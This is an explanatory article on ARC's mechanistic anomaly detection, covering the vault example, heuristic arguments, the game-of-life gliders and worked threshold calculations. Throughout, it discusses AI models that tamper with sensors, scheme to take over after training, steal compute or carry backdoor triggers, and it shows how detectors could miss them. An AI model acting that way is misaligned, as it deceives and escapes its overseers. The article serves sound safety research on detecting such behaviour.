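# What counts as an anomaly when a model's normal behaviour has several mechanisms

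## Mechanistic anomaly detection and the idea of a normal reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed safety technique for machine-learning models. It flags an input when the model's output comes from a different internal mechanism than its outputs on trusted data, which are inputs on which people are prepared to assume that the model behaves acceptably. The flagged output may look ordinary. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future machine-learning systems with human interests. The main source for the idea is ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano wrote in 2022 about joint work with Mark Xu.

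The technique is easiest to describe for a model that behaves well for a single reason. A large trained model may well have many mechanisms behind its good behaviour, some of them rarely active. An unusual mechanism on a new input may then be rare but harmless, and a harmful mechanism that was occasionally active on the trusted data may pass as normal. So it is not obvious what should count as an anomaly.

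### The diamond in the vault

ARC's standard example is a vault that holds a diamond, with several cameras pointed at it. A machine-learning model, the predictor, forecasts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner could choose a plan for guarding the diamond by picking one for which the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera at the end. But a diamond can appear on camera either because the plan kept robbers out or because it let someone swap the diamond for a fake, or feed the cameras a false picture after the theft. Making measurements look good without making the measured situation good is called sensor tampering. In a July 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Xu explained that the diamond always stands for a human being who is happy, healthy and alive.

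Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, gives a small real example of the same failure. OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a yellow ball, but the arm learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it seemed to be grasping the ball. A second camera at another angle would have exposed this. Neyman worries about a system advanced enough to exploit any remaining gaps in what its overseers can see. Almost by assumption, the overseers then can't distinguish success from deception by observation, though the model's internal computation might still differ between the two.

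*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the wider problem of getting a model to report facts that it represents internally but that do not show on camera. This problem is known as eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. A predictor that correctly forecasts the picture from a tampered camera probably represents the tampering somewhere in its computation, since the forecast depends on it. Mechanistic anomaly detection treats "the diamond stayed in the vault" as the normal reason for a diamond to appear on camera, and checks whether a new forecast has the same reason behind it. This requires neither questioning the model nor describing in advance what tampering would look like.

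### The formal setup

Xu introduced the idea to Filan with the example of a widget factory. The factory's owner cannot say exactly what makes a widget bad, but knows that the average widget is good. So the owner measures every widget and holds back any that lies several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. This is ordinary anomaly detection, and it works as long as whatever makes a widget bad affects something the owner can measure. If a model might tamper with the measurements, the owner has to look at how the product was made.

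Christiano's formal version begins with a function *f* that maps each input to a real number representing some property of the model's output. For the vault, *f*(*x*) could be 1 if the model forecasts a safe-looking diamond on input *x*, and 0 otherwise. On a set *D* of trusted inputs, *f* varies around its mean E[*f*]. Given a new input *x*\*, the problem is to determine how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on *D*, and how much comes from new ones.

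Suppose the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond on half the inputs in *D*, and its forecast depends on whether the guards locked the door. Then E[*f*] = 0.5. On *x*\* the predictor forecasts a diamond, so *f*(*x*\*) = 1, which is 0.5 above the average. If the forecast again depends on the locked door in the usual way, the normal reasons explain the whole difference. If the predictor instead represents an open door, a missing diamond and a photograph taped over the lens, the normal reasons explain none of it, even though *f*(*x*\*) is still 1.

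This can happen even when the input *x*\* looks ordinary. ARC notes that a model may behave anomalously on an innocuous sample from *D* and normally on an outlier, so looking for strange inputs is the wrong test. A more appealing shortcut is to record the model's activations on *D*, the numbers it computes between input and output, and flag any new input whose activations lie far from them.

Neyman objects that outlier detection, at least in its naive form, gives every direction in activation space equal importance, although some directions influence the model's behaviour far more than others. It would flag a large deviation in a direction that has no effect on behaviour, and might miss a small deviation in a direction that matters a great deal. Neyman also argues that rescaling each direction by how much it varies on *D* does not obviously help, because a quantity can vary very little and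 still determine the output.

The other objection is that anomalousness may not be a linear function of the activations, though such methods may work reasonably well when it is. Suppose three activations are always +1 or −1, and their product is always +1 on *D*. If the four combinations that satisfy this are equally common, each activation averages zero and no two are correlated. A detector that records only averages and correlations then has no basis for flagging (−1, +1, +1), even though the product is −1 for the first time. If the model's good behaviour depends on the product, the detector has missed the relevant change.

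Neyman's remedy is to find features of the activations that causally explain why the model performs so well on *D*, and to look for outliers among those features. (Neyman's example of a simple feature is a product of three activations.) One then uses the same features to predict how well the model does on *x*\*. Running the model would measure this directly, but the prediction tests whether the same explanation applies to *x*\*. If the features are enough to predict the good result, the model got it in the usual way. Otherwise, something outside the explanation produced it, and the input should be flagged.

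### Mechanisms, explanations and heuristic arguments

All of this depends on what "explain" means. One easy explanation for why the predictor forecasts stable diamonds is that its developers trained it to match reality, where diamonds stay put. ARC calls this the teleological explanation and sets it aside. After training, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) determine what the model computes, so it should be possible to give a mechanistic explanation, which accounts for the behaviour from the weights and the distribution of inputs alone. This explanation can differ between two predictors with the same forecasts. A simple predictor might treat the diamond as a basic object that persists by assumption. A more complex one might simulate physics, with the diamond as a stable pattern of atoms and its persistence as a distant consequence.

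A mechanism is, loosely, a way the computation produces the behaviour. Christiano gives some possible examples from language models. A character in a story may answer a factual question wrongly because the model does not have the answer, or because the model represents the character as ignorant or lying. A model asked whether at least one of two statements is true may answer yes based on either statement.

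In his interview with Xu, Filan raised the harder case of an AI that plans every day to behave well until day 50 and then take over, so that its reasoning on day 50 is arguably the same as before. Xu answered by asking for an argument that makes the good behaviour in training unsurprising. If training stops at day 40, that argument has to include the claim that the check "is it before day 50?" always comes out true. On day 50 the check comes out false, so that step of the argument fails and the detector can flag the input, even if nobody can tell what the AI is about to do. By contrast, a model that has learned to add and is then given larger numbers than before still uses the same algorithm, so Xu would not want a flag.

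Filan was not fully satisfied, because a person learning chess for the first time reasons in the same way as before only at a very high level of description. At that level, an AI that always waits for its chance to take over is also doing the same thing every day. Xu accepted this as a valid objection. Whether two behaviours count as having the same mechanism depends heavily on how detailed the explanation is, and the informal notion of a mechanism does not specify the level of detail.

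ARC's candidate for a formal notion is the heuristic argument, which, unlike a proof, gives a best guess that further arguments can revise. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) builds such arguments mainly by treating two quantities as independent until someone points out a connection, so the default estimate of E[*XY*] is E[*X*]E[*Y*]. Its leading example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to *N* is prime with probability of about 1/ln *N*, so if "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about *N*/(ln *N*)² twin primes up to *N*. But when *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. For pairs *x* and *x* + 1, the default estimate is far too high because one of the two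 numbers is always even, and pointing this out is enough to correct it.

For a neural network, the quantity to estimate would be something like the average of *f* on *D*. Suppose each of two cameras shows the diamond on half the inputs. If the cameras were independent, both would show it at once on a quarter of the inputs, so if both in fact show it on half, the argument must include what links them. The program that turns such arguments into a number, the heuristic estimator, is the counterpart of a proof checker. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, including respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but they knew of no estimator that has all six. Christiano conceded in 2022 that there was no adequate notion of explanation yet, and named causal scrubbing, a method from the research group Redwood Research, as another possible route to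 one. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher's personal account of the agenda, states that ARC still has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on why models perform well at all.

### The test when there is one normal reason

The intended test is clear enough in a simple case, even without a definition. Suppose the predictor simulates physics, and on the trusted data there is one explanation, π, for why the diamond looks the same from one video frame to the next. The explanation is that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that does not change between frames, so the image does not change either.

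Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames. The forecast images are exactly as before, but π relies on the atoms staying where they were, and in the predictor's simulation they do not. The image stays constant because the robber studied the diamond's appearance and built something that reflects light in nearly the same way. So π does not account for the forecast, and the test flags the input.

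ARC's text describes two ways a robber might try to get around this. Tampering with the cameras fails because they no longer record light from the diamond, which π also requires. Swapping the diamond for a replica that is perfect down to the position of each atom leaves the arrangement of atoms unchanged. Christiano replies that π includes a reason the arrangement is stable, which is that the forces between the atoms hold them in place against small disturbances. A theft is an enormous disturbance engineered to leave the arrangement unchanged, so the usual reason does not cover it. Christiano suggests that if a robber did find an action that kept the diamond on camera for exactly the normal reason, one could plausibly define that action as not stealing the diamond.

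The argument about the replica works only because π goes down to the forces between atoms. If the explanation had stopped at "the atoms are in the same positions in both frames", the perfect replica would have passed. The atoms and the robber are parts of the predictor's simulation, and the test concerns how the predictor reaches its forecast, before anyone has carried out the plan. The test therefore could not detect a swap that the predictor did not represent.

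### When there is more than one reason

The story of the swapped diamond has a single explanation, π, but Christiano did not expect this to be true of real models. In an appendix to the same ARC text, he writes that the explanation "need not be a single monolithic story", especially for a messy system full of heuristics. For example, a thousand different heuristics might explain why images do not change over time. In the simplest version, there are *n* separate reasons, no two of which ever apply together, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ. The regularity then has probability *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ, and for any given input one can ask how far each reason is responsible.

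The list may also include unwanted mechanisms. Sensor tampering can have a small probability on the training distribution even if the data contains no example of it, and the best explanation of why diamonds appear on camera would then include tampering alongside the legitimate mechanisms. Checking whether the explanation covers an input would no longer be a safe test, because a tampered input could pass. Christiano proposes letting an explanation drop mechanisms as long as it loses no more than a small fraction ε of the trusted behaviour, but this fix depends on how common each mechanism is.

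It also depends on there being separate mechanisms to drop. Christiano grants that real explanations will not separate as neatly as terms in a sum. In the interview with Filan, Xu went further and doubted that there are distinct mechanisms at all. Xu's point was that you usually can't count the mechanisms behind a computer program's behaviour, because one process splits in two and a branch then interacts with a third. On this view, a heuristic argument is a set of mechanisms together with the ways they relate, though Xu said even that description is not quite right. Xu still thought that when an explanation has the form "A or B", it is reasonable to ask which of the two is at work on a particular input.

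If Xu is right, how common a mechanism is depends partly on how we divide behaviour into mechanisms. The persistence of objects, counted as one mechanism, may account for nearly all the trusted behaviour, but if we divide it into a thousand equally common heuristics, each accounts for about a tenth of a percent and could be as rare as tampering.

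## Thought experiments: why a list of cases does not settle what is normal

Suppose a model's behaviour does divide cleanly into mechanisms, and the predictor from the vault example forecasts a diamond on camera in three cases. In case A, the diamond stays on its stand. In case B, which is rare and harmless, a guard knocks it off and puts it back between two frames. In case C, a thief takes it and leaves a photograph in front of the lens. An explanation of why the predictor so often forecasts a diamond then has the form "A, or B, or C".

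There are two simple ways to turn this explanation into a test. The first compares each new input with the most common case. It flags the thief, but it also flags the guard, because the diamond did not stay still. The second, the any-case test, passes an input if at least one case in the explanation accounts for it. It passes the guard, but it also passes the thief, because C is one of the listed cases.

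Choosing trusted data without any tampering does not keep C off the list, because tampering can still have a small probability on the distribution the data came from. In the interview with Filan, Xu put a rough limit on this probability. If a million samples contain no disaster, disasters can't be much more common than one in a million. But they can still be rarer, and a mechanism active on one input in ten million has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a million independent samples.

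### Gliders, coincidences and acorns

ARC's 2022 *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through the problem in a much simpler setting. The game of life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, which change step by step under fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells. In empty space, it reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

Imagine scientists who know none of this and see only the readings of two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. The lower sensor fires exactly 100 steps after the upper one on 0.01% of time steps, a hundred times the 0.0001% expected if the sensors were independent. The scientists guess that some object travels between the sensors. They train a model that reproduces the readings, then look for the object inside the model.

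Suppose the model fills a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and then applies the rules. An argument that treats every cell as independent predicts no link between the sensors. A better argument includes the facts that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance, that the glider usually has a clear path, and that it then sets off both sensors 100 steps apart. This predicts paired firings on about 0.004% of time steps, which is less than the true rate but forty times the first estimate. We can also test any particular pair of firings by checking in the model's grid whether a glider appeared and had a clear path.

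The test works as long as gliders are the only reason in the argument, but a fuller argument might include three. In ARC's illustration, a glider causes a paired firing on 0.004% of time steps, coincidence on 0.0001%, and an acorn on 0.000001%. An acorn is a different pattern, which appears between the sensors and expands until it reaches both. (ARC was not sure that an acorn could do this.) On these figures, gliders account for about 97.5% of the paired firings, coincidence for 2.4% and acorns for 0.02%. The any-case test accepts all three, so it detects gliders less reliably when the explanation is more accurate.

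The scientists can remove coincidence from the list by looking for an explanation of the correlation between the sensors, because coincidence adds to the number of paired firings but not to the correlation. But if the sensors are themselves made of cells, someone could build a machine in the game of life to convince the scientists that a glider is present. Such machines would account for a tiny part of the correlation, so they would stay on the list.

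At that point ARC falls back on frequency. The scientists set a threshold, such as 99.9% of the correlation, and look for gliders in whatever explains at least that much. This suits them because they only want gliders and can reject acorns without loss. The vault's owner would lose something, because a threshold that rejects rare mechanisms also rejects the guard who puts the diamond back.

Even the scientists may reject too much, because they wanted to detect gliders and their test detects anomalies instead. A glider gun is a pattern that emits one glider after another. If a gun forms by chance, each of its gliders can set off both sensors, and most people would say that a glider caused the readings. ARC nevertheless expects the test to flag these readings, because the explanation includes the fact that gliders form at random at the start, and these gliders come from a gun.

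### Requiring the full explanation

A natural response is to use a stricter test. Perhaps a new input should count as normal only if the full explanation of the trusted behaviour accounts for it, not just one case within that explanation.

ARC demanded something close to this in its early texts. In the appendix on "narrow" elicitation, Christiano and colleagues require a way to distinguish the expected causal history of an observation from every alternative. If a person looks healthy on camera, the expected history is that the person is healthy and the camera works. The alternatives include a moving picture, trained actors, and tiny computers that control the person's neurons. If an alternative is what actually happened, the AI does not have to describe it. It may even answer that the observation "just happened by chance", as long as it does not report the expected history.

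ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* adds that an explanation must be specific enough to distinguish a real person in front of the camera from a tampered camera. In its deliberately simplified example, a single neuron represents whether a person is in front of the camera. An explanation that uses this neuron covers a face that appears because someone is there, but not one that appears because the camera shows a photograph.

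Both demands help to tell mechanisms apart, but someone still has to decide which mechanisms are normal. If we separate the expected history from all others, the guard is grouped with the thief. A very specific explanation can list people and photographs separately and still include both.

Whether requiring the full explanation helps depends on how its parts are combined. If the explanation is "A or B or C", it holds whenever at least one of the three cases is active on an input, so requiring it is the same as applying the any-case test. The thief's photograph activates C, so the thief still passes.

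If the explanation is "A and B and C", it holds only when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1. On an ordinary day *a* is 1 while *b* and *c* are 0, so an ordinary input fails. In the simplest setting that ARC considers, no two reasons ever apply together, so every input fails, including the trusted ones.

The demand does make sense within a single case. The glider argument applies only when a glider appears and its path is clear. Likewise, the usual argument did not cover the perfect replica of the diamond, because one of its steps was missing. Every step of an argument must hold, but only one entry in a list of cases has to, so the demand is strict for an explanation with one case and empty for an explanation with many.

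One way to sharpen it is to test the input against parts of the explanation. An input then passes only if every part that accounts for nearly all the trusted behaviour also accounts for the input. Another way is to restrict how an explanation may split into cases, though the test over parts needs some such restriction anyway.

ARC shows why with an arbitrary event *X*, such as one particular cell being alive and another dead. Anyone can split the claim "gliders sometimes travel between the sensors" into "*X* happens and a glider travels" and "*X* does not happen and a glider travels". For any new input, they can choose an *X* that is true of it but almost never true on the trusted data. The part of the argument that assumes *X* is false then explains nearly all the trusted behaviour but not the new input, so the test would flag every input.

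A complete ban on cases would go too far. If a program outputs 1 whenever either of two unrelated conditions is true, then a correct explanation needs two cases. ARC therefore tries to exclude only the artificial splits, and suggests two ways to do so:

- If the argument that the glider reaches the lower sensor never uses *X*, it works equally well when *X* is false. It could then still count as covering an input outside its stated case.
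- The test could start from one fixed explanation and consider only parts of that explanation. If the explanation never mentions *X*, none of its parts assumes anything about *X*.

Either would deal with an irrelevant cell in a distant corner of the grid. It is less clear what to do when an argument depends only slightly on an assumption, for example when a glider's path contains a little debris that happens not to matter. If the test starts from a fixed explanation, the number of flags also depends heavily on how that explanation happens to be divided. An explanation made up of many small cases would produce more flags than a unified one. ARC had earlier hoped that the simplest explanation would leave out oddities such as acorns, but came to doubt that this would always work.

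### How finely to draw the cases

The verdict can change with how the cases are divided. Suppose a glider hits a piece of debris, starts to fall apart, and then hits a second piece that restores it. ARC would probably not count the resulting pair of firings as caused by a glider, because a particular crash of this kind is very rare on the trusted data. But ARC makes an exception if there is a systematic reason why gliders survive many different crashes.

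Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are a thousand kinds of survivable crash, each responsible for 0.001% of the correlation. The scientists insist on explaining 99.9% of it, so they can leave out 0.1%. If each kind of crash is a separate case, they can leave out any one of them, and an input with that crash is flagged. If all the crashes form a single case, "gliders tend to survive crashes", that case accounts for 1% of the correlation, so they can't leave it out and the same input is not flagged.

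The level of detail in the normal explanation also matters. Christiano and colleagues imagine that Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and Bob answers "7" only because tiny machines in his brain affected a neuron. They would accept "randomness" as the explanation, because people have no more detailed account of why someone picks 7. If Alice instead asks for the capital of France, and a machine in Bob's brain works out the answer and makes him say "Paris", it is plainly wrong to explain his answer by what he learned in school. Machines interfere with Bob's neurons in both cases, but the interference counts as abnormal only in the second, because only that case's normal explanation includes something the machine has replaced.

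Explanations can also differ in how far back in time they go. ARC considers a strawberry grown from a synthetic copy of a strawberry genome. The plant and its fruit develop in the usual way, but the genes occur together because a machine copied them, not because the plant descends from other strawberry plants. On ARC's approach, this is not a strawberry, though many people would happily eat it and regard it as a rare but harmless case.

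ARC also rejects a replica that matches a strawberry atom for atom, even if the replica is harmless. The text's author at first took this for a bug but later decided it was right, because otherwise an AI asked to transport someone could kill the passenger and build a perfect copy at the destination.

Filan's model that behaves well until day 50 raises the problem of detail in its clearest form. Filan's version looks up today's date in a plan with entries for different days, whereas Xu's version only checks whether it is before day 50. If training ends on day 40, the verdict depends on which description of the normal mechanism the detector uses:

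| Normal mechanism | Day 45, model behaves well | Day 50, model takes over |
|---|---|---|
| The model does what its plan prescribes for today | Pass | Pass |
| It is before day 50, so the model behaves well | Pass | Flag |
| It is one of days 1 to 40, and the plan prescribes good behaviour for each of them | Flag | Flag |

Only the description with the single check gives the right result on both days. That alone is no reason to adopt it, since the detector is supposed to work without anyone knowing the right result. But "the model does what its plan prescribes" can be rejected on principle, because the explanation has to account for good behaviour on the trusted data. A model that follows a plan behaves well only if the plan is good, so the explanation must include what the plan prescribes for the days in that data. The choice between the other two descriptions should depend on what the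 model actually computes. If it compares the date with 50, day 45 is normal. If it looks up a separate entry for each day, day 45 is new, and the detector raises a false alarm.

Xu's general rule was to flag an input whenever something that was constant in training takes a new value. Xu noted a drawback of this rule, which is that for a model that has only seen dates before 2023, the date 2024 is just as new as day 50. Filan recalled Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, whose users insisted that it was 2023 although nobody had done so in training. Filan added that a change like this affects many other things.

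We can't just tell the detector to ignore dates, because a new year is harmless for most models but could be the trigger for a deceptive one. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, uses the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

An explanation of why Hilton's model behaves well in training has to mention that it is not yet 2032. The explanation for an honest model that adds numbers never uses the year, and under the first of ARC's two suggestions it would still cover inputs from 2032. That suggestion would therefore classify both models correctly. But a model that writes about current events probably uses the year in many places, and each could cause a false alarm.

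Xu thought false alarms would be acceptable if the world changed slowly. People could approve all the mechanisms that were active in training, flag everything else, and later approve any flagged mechanism that turned out to be harmless. With a million training samples, Xu expected a false alarm on roughly one input in a million, because anything more common would already have appeared.

This is a fair estimate for a single rare mechanism, but it can be badly wrong when there are many rare ones. Suppose the good behaviour consists of a million equally common mechanisms. A million random samples would miss about 37% of them, so about 37% of new inputs would cause a false alarm. Without changing the model, we could instead divide the same behaviour into a thousand equally common mechanisms. The samples would then almost certainly include them all, and there would be no false alarms.

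### A model with only one motive

Filan also objects that an AI might always be waiting for its chance to take over, which is harder to deal with than the calendar. Such a scheming model gives good answers in training because bad ones would lead its developers to change it, and later turns against them because it can then gain more by doing so. All its behaviour comes from one mechanism, which is to do whatever is to its advantage.

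Even the strict test, which compares each input with the most common case, fails here. It flagged the thief in the earlier example, although it also flagged the guard. In this example, the most common case covers both the betrayal and the good behaviour, and there is no rare case to leave out. The model might also have carried out small acts of sabotage in training that nobody noticed, in which case even a more detailed explanation would contain precedents for the betrayal.

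The best reply is that "it was to the model's advantage" is an incomplete explanation, because it leaves out why this particular output was advantageous. Good behaviour was advantageous in training partly because the model predicted that any takeover attempt would fail, but by the time of the betrayal it predicts success. An explanation that includes the prediction of failure therefore no longer applies, just as the day-50 explanation no longer applies once the check comes out false.

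ARC's example of a schemer supports this reply. A network learns to predict videos, but its real aim is for the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. In training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive. After deployment, it deliberately gives some wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. ARC hopes to explain the variation in the network's output. On the trusted data, the output varies because the network's beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same. After deployment, the output also varies with the network's strategy. The desire for paperclips never changes, so it can't by itself explain why the output differs from one input to the next.

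Xu made a related point when Filan asked about an AI that tampers with two sensors. Filan suggested that one mechanism, the AI wanting a diamond to appear, could explain both false readings. Xu answered that wanting something does not make it happen, so the explanation also has to cover how the AI's action affected each sensor. But Xu was unsure how anyone could trust the training data if the AI had been trying to make things look good all along. One idea was to start with a network whose weights are still random, which can't do anything as coherent as hacking sensors, and compare later versions with it.

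The reply is stronger against a patient schemer than against one that takes small opportunities. Suppose that in training a model estimates its chance of a successful takeover at anything from 0 to 10%, and that it acts only if the chance is above 50%. Its estimate varies but never exceeds the threshold, so a betrayal at 60% is clearly new. Now suppose the model also steals a little computing time whenever it expects nobody to notice. Then "the model expects to get away with it" is already one of the mechanisms on the trusted data. It would be case C in a list of cases, and the any-case test would pass it.

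Requiring the extra detail in every explanation helps the detector catch more betrayals, but also makes it flag more harmless behaviour. For example, a well-meaning model playing its first game of chess has a new reason to think that its actions serve its aims, just as a schemer does on the day of its coup.

### Safe distillation

ARC often works with an easier version of the problem, safe distillation, in which nobody has to define a normal mechanism. Suppose a trusted model T reasons slowly, with long written chains of thought. Its developers train a second model, U, to give the same answers much faster. U might be a schemer that imitates T in training and stops when it is deployed. An anomaly is then an input on which U's answer differs from T's. The detector has to find these inputs in about the time U takes to run, so it can't run T to check.

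This definition removes the dilemma. Reaching T's answer in some rare way is not an anomaly, but giving a harmful answer that T would not give is one, even if U's motive has not changed. The definition works best for yes-or-no questions, because two good answers to an open question can differ. It also changes the problem, since U may give T's answer for a bad reason and still pass. And it requires a trustworthy T. In the vault, T would have to determine whether the diamond is there even when the tampering is good enough to fool people.

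A fast detector may be possible, because U learned to give T's answers. Something inside U may still represent what T would answer, even when U answers differently. Finding that representation is difficult, but one could try to match parts of U's computation with parts of T's that play the same role, and then use the matched parts to predict T's answer.

In chess, for example, let T be the minimax algorithm, which chooses a move by working through every possible continuation of the game, and so takes exponentially long. Let U be a strong neural network. They will often choose the same move, but U can't contain anything that corresponds to most of the positions T considers. It is hard to see how matching their parts could explain why they agree, let alone reveal that U has made a bad move on purpose.

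The problem remains when T is less extreme. U may produce its answer in a single pass through its network, while T writes out pages of reasoning. If the models can also search the web or consult people, they will agree partly because of facts about websites and people that neither computation contains.

The developers can still run T on a limited number of inputs and collect cases where U gave the right answer. But a detector that starts from those cases has to infer what is normal for U from examples, which is the general problem again. T would let the developers check afterwards whether a flag was justified, but it would not give the detector a way to decide when to raise one.

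## Calculating which inputs are flagged when mechanisms have different frequencies

Christiano's proposed rule for flagging inputs relies on how common each mechanism is. We don't need to know which mechanisms are harmful, as long as these together account for very little of the behaviour on trusted data. In ARC's simplest case, with *N* disjoint reasons of probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, we can calculate exactly which inputs the test flags.

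### The every-sufficient-explanation test

Suppose the behaviour is that the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera. Its probability on the trusted distribution is the sum of the *N* probabilities, and the share *s*ₖ of reason *k* is *p*ₖ divided by that sum. The test then has four steps:

1. Choose a tolerance ε at least as large as the combined share of all the harmful reasons.
2. Form every sufficient sub-explanation, which is any set of reasons whose shares add up to at least 1 − ε. (Christiano's term for such a set is "plausibly good".)
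3. For a new input on which the predictor forecasts a diamond, work out how much of the forecast each of these sets explains.
4. Take the smallest of these amounts. If some sufficient set does not explain the forecast, flag the input.

A mechanism's share can differ from its probability. If the predictor forecasts a diamond on only half the trusted inputs, tampering that occurs with probability 0.0001 has a share of 0.0002, so ε must be at least 0.0002.

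The test checks so many sets because the vault's owner does not know which one contains exactly the harmless reasons. If the harmful reasons have a combined share of at most ε, the harmless ones account for at least 1 − ε, so the right set is among the candidates. That set explains nothing about a forecast due to tampering, so the smallest amount explained by any candidate is zero and the test flags the input. On these assumptions, the test never misses pure tampering. The drawback is that other candidate sets leave out harmless reasons, and the test has to treat each of them as possibly the right one.

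Erik Jenner and colleagues, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, describe the same idea as a search for an explanation that works on the trusted data but not on the new input, which is flagged if the search succeeds. In the interview with Filan, Xu gave a similar rule of thumb, which is to be suspicious if leaving something out worsens the average prediction by one part in a thousand but ruins the prediction for this input.

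Now take an input that is due wholly to reason *k*. A set that includes *k* explains the whole forecast, and a set that omits it explains none of it. So the test flags the input if some sufficient set omits *k*. The largest set without *k* contains all the other reasons and has a share of 1 − *s*ₖ. It is sufficient if 1 − *s*ₖ ≥ 1 − ε, and if it is not sufficient, no smaller set without *k* can be. The test therefore flags the input exactly when

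*s*ₖ ≤ ε.

Comparing each mechanism's share with ε flags the same inputs as checking every subset of mechanisms, which would be impractical with a thousand mechanisms because they have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. The test uses the explanation only to identify which mechanism is at work and how common it is. A wholly new mechanism has a share of zero, so the test always flags it.

### A worked example

Suppose the forecast has four possible reasons on trusted data, with invented shares of 0.90, 0.0989, 0.001 and 0.0001. The last is tampering, and the third is the guard's harmless accident from the earlier example. The verdicts at four different tolerances are as follows:

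| Reason for the forecast | Share | ε = 0.00005 | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.002 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes near the diamond | 0.90 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Someone tries the door and the lock holds | 0.0989 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| A guard knocks the diamond off and puts it back | 0.001 | Pass | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| A thief leaves a photograph in front of the lens | 0.0001 | Pass | Flag | Flag | Flag |

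At ε = 0.0005, tampering is the only reason rare enough to leave out. The full list and the list without tampering are therefore the only sufficient sub-explanations. Both cover the guard, so the test flags only tampering. At ε = 0.002, we can leave out the guard, tampering or both, since their combined frequency is only 0.0011, and the test flags both. The test gives the right verdict on all four reasons if ε is at least 0.0001 and less than 0.001.

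The outer columns match the two simple tests from the thought experiments. When ε is too small to leave anything out, the test is the same as the any-case test, which does not flag the thief. At ε = 0.1, we can leave out everything except the most common reason, and the test flags anything that differs from it.

If we swap the last two shares, so that the guard's accident has a share of 0.0001 and tampering has a share of 0.001, no choice of ε flags the thief and passes the guard. If ε is below 0.0001, the test passes both. If ε is at least 0.0001 but below 0.001, the test flags the guard and passes the thief, which is the worst result. If ε is 0.001 or more, the test flags both.

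The detector cannot detect the swap because the calculation doesn't use the labels "guard" and "thief". The test works only if every harmful reason is rarer than every harmless reason the owner wants to keep. Otherwise, the detector needs information besides the shares, such as the comparison between two sensors that Christiano also proposes.

### Inputs with more than one cause

Disjoint reasons never apply together, but step 4 of the test produces an amount, so we can also apply the test to a forecast with two causes. Suppose a photograph covers half the lens and the other half shows the real, undisturbed diamond. Half the forecast is due to the most common reason and half to tampering. With the original shares and ε = 0.0005, we can leave out tampering but not the most common reason, so the smallest amount explained is 0.5.

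If the forecast is due half to tampering and half to the guard's accident, the result depends more on ε:

- At ε = 0.0005, only tampering can go, so the smallest amount is 0.5.
- At ε = 0.001, either of the two can go but not both, since their combined share is 0.0011. The smallest amount is still 0.5.
- At ε = 0.002, both can go at once and the smallest amount is zero.

In general, the test has to find the set of reasons that accounts for the most of the new forecast while its combined share on trusted data stays within ε. This is a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit.

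ε should cover the combined share of the harmful reasons, because a single input can involve more than one of them. Suppose there are two kinds of tampering, each with a share of 0.0003. A tolerance of 0.0005 is enough to flag either kind alone. But if a thief uses both, each for half of the picture, the test can leave out only one of them and still counts half the forecast as explained. With ε at 0.0006 or more, the test can leave out both, and the smallest amount explained falls to zero.

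Christiano's outline does not specify how small the amount has to be before the owner rejects a plan. Rejecting anything below 1 would catch the half-covered lens, but it would also rule out a forecast that is one percent due to a guard's accident. If the owner rejects only zero, a thief could avoid rejection by leaving part of the real diamond in view.

### When there are very many mechanisms

The test can flag more than a fraction ε of trusted inputs. Each sufficient sub-explanation loses at most ε of the trusted behaviour, but different inputs can fail under different sub-explanations.

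ARC gives an extreme example in which ε is one in a billion and a billion equally important factors, perhaps types of object permanence, drive the original behaviour. Suppose the diamond appears safe on a new input because of type 79,927,168. A sub-explanation without that type loses only a billionth of the trusted behaviour, so it is sufficient, and the test flags the input. The same is true of every other type, so the test flags every trusted input, even though each sub-explanation that omits one type covers all but a billionth of them.

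The fraction of trusted inputs that the test flags is the sum of the shares no larger than ε. There are at most *N* of these, so the sum is at most *N*ε. With a thousand mechanisms and a tolerance of one in a million, the test flags at most 0.1% of trusted inputs. With a billion mechanisms and a tolerance of one in a billion, *N*ε is 1, so the bound doesn't rule out flagging every trusted input.

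*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses the same calculation in a setting where it provably works. An attacker secretly changes a function's output on a randomly chosen trigger input but leaves it the same on nearly all others. A defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to determine which. In one result, the function is a decision tree, which checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf with the answer. Each leaf is in effect a disjoint reason for the output. If the input bits are random, a leaf reached after checking *d* different bits has probability 2⁻ᵈ.

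The defender rejects an input if the probability that a random input reaches the same leaf is at most δ/*s*, where *s* is the maximum number of leaves the tree may have and δ is the acceptable rate of false alarms. Since the tree has at most *s* leaves, the rejected leaves together receive at most a fraction δ of random inputs. With *s* = 1,000 and δ = 1%, the cutoff is one in 100,000, and the defender rejects any input for which the tree checks at least 17 different bits.

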